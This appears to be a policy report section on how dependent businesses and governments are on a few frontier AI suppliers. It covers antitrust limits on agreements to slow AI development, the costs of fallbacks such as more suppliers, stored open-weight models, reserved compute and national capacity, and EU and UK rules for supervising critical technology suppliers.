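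### Competition law and agreements to slow down

Economists who study the AI market tend to worry about too little competition. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue that large economies of scale in computing, data and talent push the market for general-purpose models towards a few companies. Their two main concerns are that the market could tip towards one dominant supplier, and that companies that own several layers of the AI stack could use their control of one layer to disadvantage rivals in another. Sastry and colleagues report a similar objection that licences for large amounts of computing power could keep out new companies and give existing ones influence over the regulator.

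A few competing developers could try to get the safety benefits of a monopoly by agreeing to slow down together. In the United States this may violate antitrust law, which can bar competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Arguing that the agreement improves safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

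On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the case relies on public statements by the companies' leaders supporting slower development. American courts usually require more than similar behaviour, because companies can reach the same decision separately. The subscribers will therefore probably need evidence that the companies actually made an agreement.

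Even a weak lawsuit could discourage companies from discussing safety with each other. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for such talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on which kinds of cooperation are legal.

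The legal risk is greatest when companies agree among themselves on how fast to develop or release models. Sharing details of a dangerous fault is easier to defend because it does not require anyone to produce less. A government could also impose the same delay on every developer by law, so the companies would not need an agreement. Such a law would be easier to enforce on a few large companies, but those companies would also have more money and more reason to influence its terms.

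## What can reduce the dependency, and at what cost?

Gas importers can buy from more exporters, store fuel, pay for spare capacity, connect their pipelines to their neighbours' or produce more at home. Each remedy has a counterpart for AI. The invented insurer handles 100 tasks a minute at its peak, and the table below shows what share of these it could still handle after each of three failures. The figures assume that A and B run on North Cloud, that A, B and C are American companies, that every provider honours its contract and that the insurer has a month to switch.

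| Remedy | Largest provider fails | North Cloud fails | US order stops A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 45% | 15% |
| A fifth provider, not American, takes a quarter of A's work | 105% | 60% | 30% |
| The insurer's own server runs an open-weight model at 15 tasks a minute | 105% | 60% | 30% |
| Provider C reserves capacity for another 20 tasks a minute | 110% | 65% | 15% |
| Portable software lets the insurer switch within an hour | 90% | 45% | 15% |
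| A national provider with its own data centre replaces A | 90% | 105% | 75% |

### Several suppliers

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries that produce frontier models, with an open-weight model as a fallback. They also suggest asking for contracts that include notice periods and help with switching. In June 2026, a US presidential memorandum similarly told the country's national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers.

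Adding suppliers improves the HHI and usually the N-1 result. The fifth provider lowers the insurer's HHI from 0.30 to 0.24, the same concentration as 4.2 equal-sized suppliers. The provider's nationality matters too, as the American restrictions in June 2026 showed. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reports that the US government held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for 12 days and cleared it on 9 July. That restriction must have begun in late June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still unavailable, so for a few days most foreign customers could get neither company's newest model.

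Buying the same model through several clouds gives even less protection against a government order. Customers who used Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms.

Providers usually charge by use, so a second contract may cost little until the user needs it. Staff time is likely to be the larger expense, because someone has to approve the second model, test every task on it and repeat the tests whenever either model changes. Model fees at Duke came to about $131,000 in 11 months, so one extra specialist could cost as much as the model. A user may also lose volume discounts. If the new provider's model is weaker, the insurer will make more mistakes every day in exchange for protection on the rare days when the first provider fails.

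More contracts do not change who makes the chips. Shared errors also limit the benefit.

### Stored models

A user can store the weights of an open-weight model and keep hardware ready to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend holding the weights locally, because a government can close a hosting service as easily as it can cut off a closed model. They also recommend regularly testing the switch to the stored model. Storing a model improves the N-1 result, but it changes the HHI only if the user runs some everyday work on that model.

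The hardware for the best open-weight models is expensive. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, while the hospital in Sapporo runs Kimi K2.6 on eight. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator. At those prices, 64 accelerators would cost $1.9 million to $3.2 million, and eight would cost $240,000 to $400,000. A small buyer might pay more, and would also need electricity and staff.

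A fallback is worth its cost if:

annual cost < days of stoppage per year × loss avoided per day

Suppose a fallback saves the insurer $100,000 for each day its usual models are unavailable, and the hardware lasts four years. At the higher price, 64 accelerators cost $800,000 a year, so they pay for themselves if the usual models are unavailable for an average of eight days a year. One 19-day suspension like Fable 5's about every two and a half years would be enough. Eight accelerators cost $100,000 a year, so one such suspension every 19 years would cover their cost. Short outages would rarely justify the larger system, since covering its annual cost would take 53 outages as long as Grok's in a single year. These figures assume both systems avoid the same loss, although the larger one could do harder work.

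Many tasks do not need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski give the examples of sorting through security logs, deciding which software flaws to repair first and reviewing code. They also cite a survey of companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of those that replied ran most of their production work on open-weight models. The start-ups that replied may be unusually keen on open models. A stored open-weight model does not improve as newer ones are released, so it becomes less useful as a fallback unless its owner replaces it.

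Stored models also carry a political risk. In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a group writing for 179 founders and companies urged officials to keep the models available. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose sales when customers run free ones.

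The 179 founders and companies wanted officials to distinguish between a model that a Chinese company operates remotely and a copy that an American company runs on its own machines. But banks may have to justify using either, because American and European regulators are asking them about Chinese-built models, according to *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

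### Computing power on call

The insurer could also pay a provider to keep machines free for it. This improves the N-1 result directly, but the protection depends on where the machines are. In the table, the reserved capacity is with Provider C, so it helps when North Cloud fails but not when the US government stops C as well.

A reservation protects the whole sector only if the provider adds machines. If the provider reserves existing idle machines for the insurer, the insurer is better protected, but other customers have fewer to use in an emergency.

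If A failed and all insurers switched at once, B, C and D would need 67% spare capacity to take over its work. In the earlier example they had 10%, so they would need about 50% more machines. If machines make up half of these providers' costs, their prices would have to rise by about 25%. A claims department that spends 2% of its budget on AI would spend about 0.5% more overall.

That may be cheap compared with idle staff, but if only one provider buys the extra machines, it will have higher costs than its rivals. Oil importers solved a similar problem by agreeing to all hold emergency stocks. AI providers or their customers might need a common rule too. Such a rule would increase demand for accelerators and electricity, so users would become more dependent on those layers, at least while companies were building the reserve.

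### Portable interfaces and data

Europe's two-way pipelines helped in 2022 because operators could send gas where it was needed. AI users can gain similar flexibility by using software that can send the same request to different models, and by keeping records, instructions and test cases in formats that don't depend on one company. Tanner and colleagues recommend open tools, standards that let systems work together, and using several clouds, but they caution that contractual safeguards have limits in a geopolitical conflict.

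Portability makes existing capacity available sooner, but it does not add capacity or reduce the HHI. If every task were ready to run on every model, the insurer could handle 90% of its peak in the first hour after A failed, instead of 75%.

Governments can share the expense of reducing dependency. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) supports common cloud standards within NATO, so that allies can buy together and are less likely to become tied to one vendor. It cites the British government's website, gov.uk, as a precedent because several allied countries have copied and adapted its code.

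If the insurer keeps its system portable by using only functions that all four providers offer, it gives up the special functions of each. It also has to test its instructions on each model.

The software that connects the models can itself become a single point of failure. If every request goes through one company's gateway, the insurer's look-through index for gateways is 1, and a fault there cuts off access to all four providers at once. The Cloudflare failure in November 2025 affected ChatGPT and Claude in this way. Connecting directly to at least two providers would reduce the risk but add more software to maintain.

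### National models and data centres

Tanner and colleagues argue that almost no country can own the whole AI stack, because its most concentrated layers are spread over several countries. Even the United States and China depend on foreign suppliers for some steps.

Woodward and Rogoyski reach the same conclusion but emphasise cost. They cite estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by 3.5 each year since 2020, and that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Meanwhile, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year.

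These two trends give a rough estimate of how far behind a national model would be. A year-old frontier model cost 1/3.5 as much to train as today's. Better methods have since cut the cost of matching it by another factor of 2.8, so a country could now match it for about a tenth of what the leader spends. If the leader spends k times as much as the country:

lag in years = ln k / ln (3.5 × 2.8)

A country that spends a tenth as much as the leader is therefore about one year behind, and one that spends a hundredth is about two years behind. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the cost of salaries and failed experiments, and assumes the country has skilled researchers and knows the latest methods, which leading companies often keep secret. If AI is now speeding up research at the leading companies, the gap in ability could be wider than the lag in years suggests.

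Most national AI projects keep foreign companies in the supply chain. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, which found that about 70% of the projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. Tanner and colleagues report that in one large project in the United Arab Emirates, the state-aligned company G42 owns the machines and Microsoft controls their operation. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing power but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

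Woodward and Rogoyski consider some narrower kinds of national capacity affordable. Their cost figures are orders of magnitude:

| National capacity | Approximate cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to a foreign model |
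| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Companies' neglect of small markets |
| Independent testing, and staff who can run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use AI |
| Legal control of data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly for lawyers and institutions | Foreign access to sensitive data |

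Britain is buying all of these and has committed £2 billion to increasing its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

If a national provider replaced A, the insurer's result after an American order would rise from 15% to 75%, but its HHI would stay at 0.30. The national provider would almost certainly use imported accelerators, so the insurer would still depend on the same chip designers and factories to replace them when they wore out.

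### The case for sovereign capacity

The case for sovereign AI does not depend on a country matching the most advanced AI. The Bennett School (2025), a public-policy school at the University of Cambridge, argues that a government limited to one vendor's terms "has rented access" rather than acquired a capability. On this view, a country that controls its own data and infrastructure can negotiate better terms with the foreign companies it still needs. A second Bennett School (2025) paper recommends that governments require foreign partners to transfer knowledge and develop systems jointly with local organisations.

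Hirschman's argument about trade and political power explains why even a second-rate fallback can be valuable. Suppose a country would lose £10 billion if a foreign government cut off its AI, and a national fallback would reduce that loss to £3 billion. The most the country should be willing to concede to keep its access then also falls to £3 billion. The fallback therefore strengthens the country's bargaining position even if the foreign government never cuts off access.

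Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars, but Galileo gave Europe a service that Washington cannot switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that weak American assurances could lead to similar duplication in AI. The case for duplication is weaker there, because a navigation system can be useful for many years, whereas an AI model falls behind within months and its owner has to keep paying for new ones.

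Countries can also gain bargaining power by specialising. The Netherlands, for example, has leverage through ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment. One witness told a UK Parliament committee that Britain should build leverage in parts of the AI stack rather than try to build all of it. The witness warned that giving up frontier models in defence to buy British ones could make the country less secure.

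Tanner and colleagues object that national projects can waste money on duplicate or unused facilities, divide markets, and give authoritarian governments another means of control. They prefer "managed interdependence", in which countries reduce the most serious risks through alliances and a choice of suppliers. Brookings, which published the report, discloses that its donors include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, all of which would lose sales if countries replaced their products. Brookings says that donations did not influence the findings.

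Governments could also negotiate guarantees of access, as they do for energy and defence supplies. Woodward and Rogoyski propose published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. Such guarantees cost little, but a government that fears an attack may break them. They also don't change any concentration index, because they make a stoppage less likely without changing the number of suppliers.

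The evidence for spending on machines that can run existing models is much stronger than the evidence for training a national rival to the frontier models. Buying the machines costs a small fraction as much as training a rival, and it directly reduces the loss after a cut-off. Research and testing skills are valuable in either case, because without them a country cannot tell whether its fallback works.

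### What would losing frontier models cost Britain?

Deciding how much to spend on these remedies requires an estimate of the potential loss. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee said that Britain had "no coherent strategic framework" for technology sovereignty and that its partners could cut off its access to AI.

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, then asked for an urgent assessment of what would happen if businesses and consumers lost frontier AI models. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), published on 19 August, summarises a Financial Times report on the request. It says that the business department was to assess the economic and security consequences, and that officials expected to finish within weeks. No figure from the assessment appears to be public.

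Any such figure will depend heavily on what the officials assume people could use instead. Britain's economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, or about £8.2 billion a day. If losing frontier models reduced output by 1% when users had no replacement, a 19-day stoppage would cost about £1.6 billion. If older or open-weight models could do 90% of the work, the cost would fall to about £160 million. If the foreign government also cut off the cloud services that run those replacements, the loss could be far greater than either figure. A useful assessment would therefore give separate estimates for losing the newest models, losing all American models, and losing both American models and American cloud services.

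### Rules for critical suppliers

To make such estimates, officials need to know which organisations use which suppliers, and for what. EU financial regulators already collect some of this information under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their IT contracts. On the standard form, they also report the subcontractors behind important services and how easily they could replace a supplier, so the registers contain much of the information a look-through index needs.

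In November 2025, European authorities used these registers to designate 19 companies for direct supervision, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the criteria include a supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in essential activities and the availability of alternatives. These criteria reflect dependency more than market share.

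The 19 companies include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. One reason may be that Anthropic was much smaller when the list was drawn up. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who helps direct DORA's oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining.

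Designation gives supervisors the power to request information, inspect a company and recommend changes, with financial penalties in some cases. Banks remain responsible for their own fallback plans. Designation may have limited force abroad. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators have over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

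Direct supervision addresses a common source of technology failures. According to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026), the first annual DORA report attributed a third of technology failures at financial firms to third parties. That figure covers all kinds of technology suppliers, so it does not measure how often AI models fail.

Britain has a separate regime under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which lets the Treasury designate critical third parties for the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to oversee. The law is not limited to cloud companies, so the Treasury could designate an AI developer, but it is unclear whether it had done so by late 2026. British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, so a designation in one place could also help the other.

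The Financial Stability Board has proposed indicators that national authorities could track, such as the time and cost of switching between AI services. The indicators cover dependence on AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI but impose no duties on them, because the Board has no power to supervise companies.

| Scheme | What it provides | Are specialist AI developers covered? |
|---|---|---|
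| DORA (EU) | Registers of contracts, and direct supervision of designated suppliers | Their contracts with financial firms are, but no developer is under direct supervision |
| Critical third parties regime (UK) | Supervision of suppliers that the Treasury designates | Only if designated; status in late 2026 unclear |
| Financial Stability Board indicators | Advice to authorities on what to measure | As a subject of measurement, without duties |

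A European regulator could use the registers to add up how much critical work would move if Provider A failed, but it would also need to know how many idle machines B, C and D had. DORA lets supervisors demand such information from designated companies, so designating the largest model developers would allow regulators to run an N-1 test for a whole sector. No bank or insurer can run that test from its own contracts.
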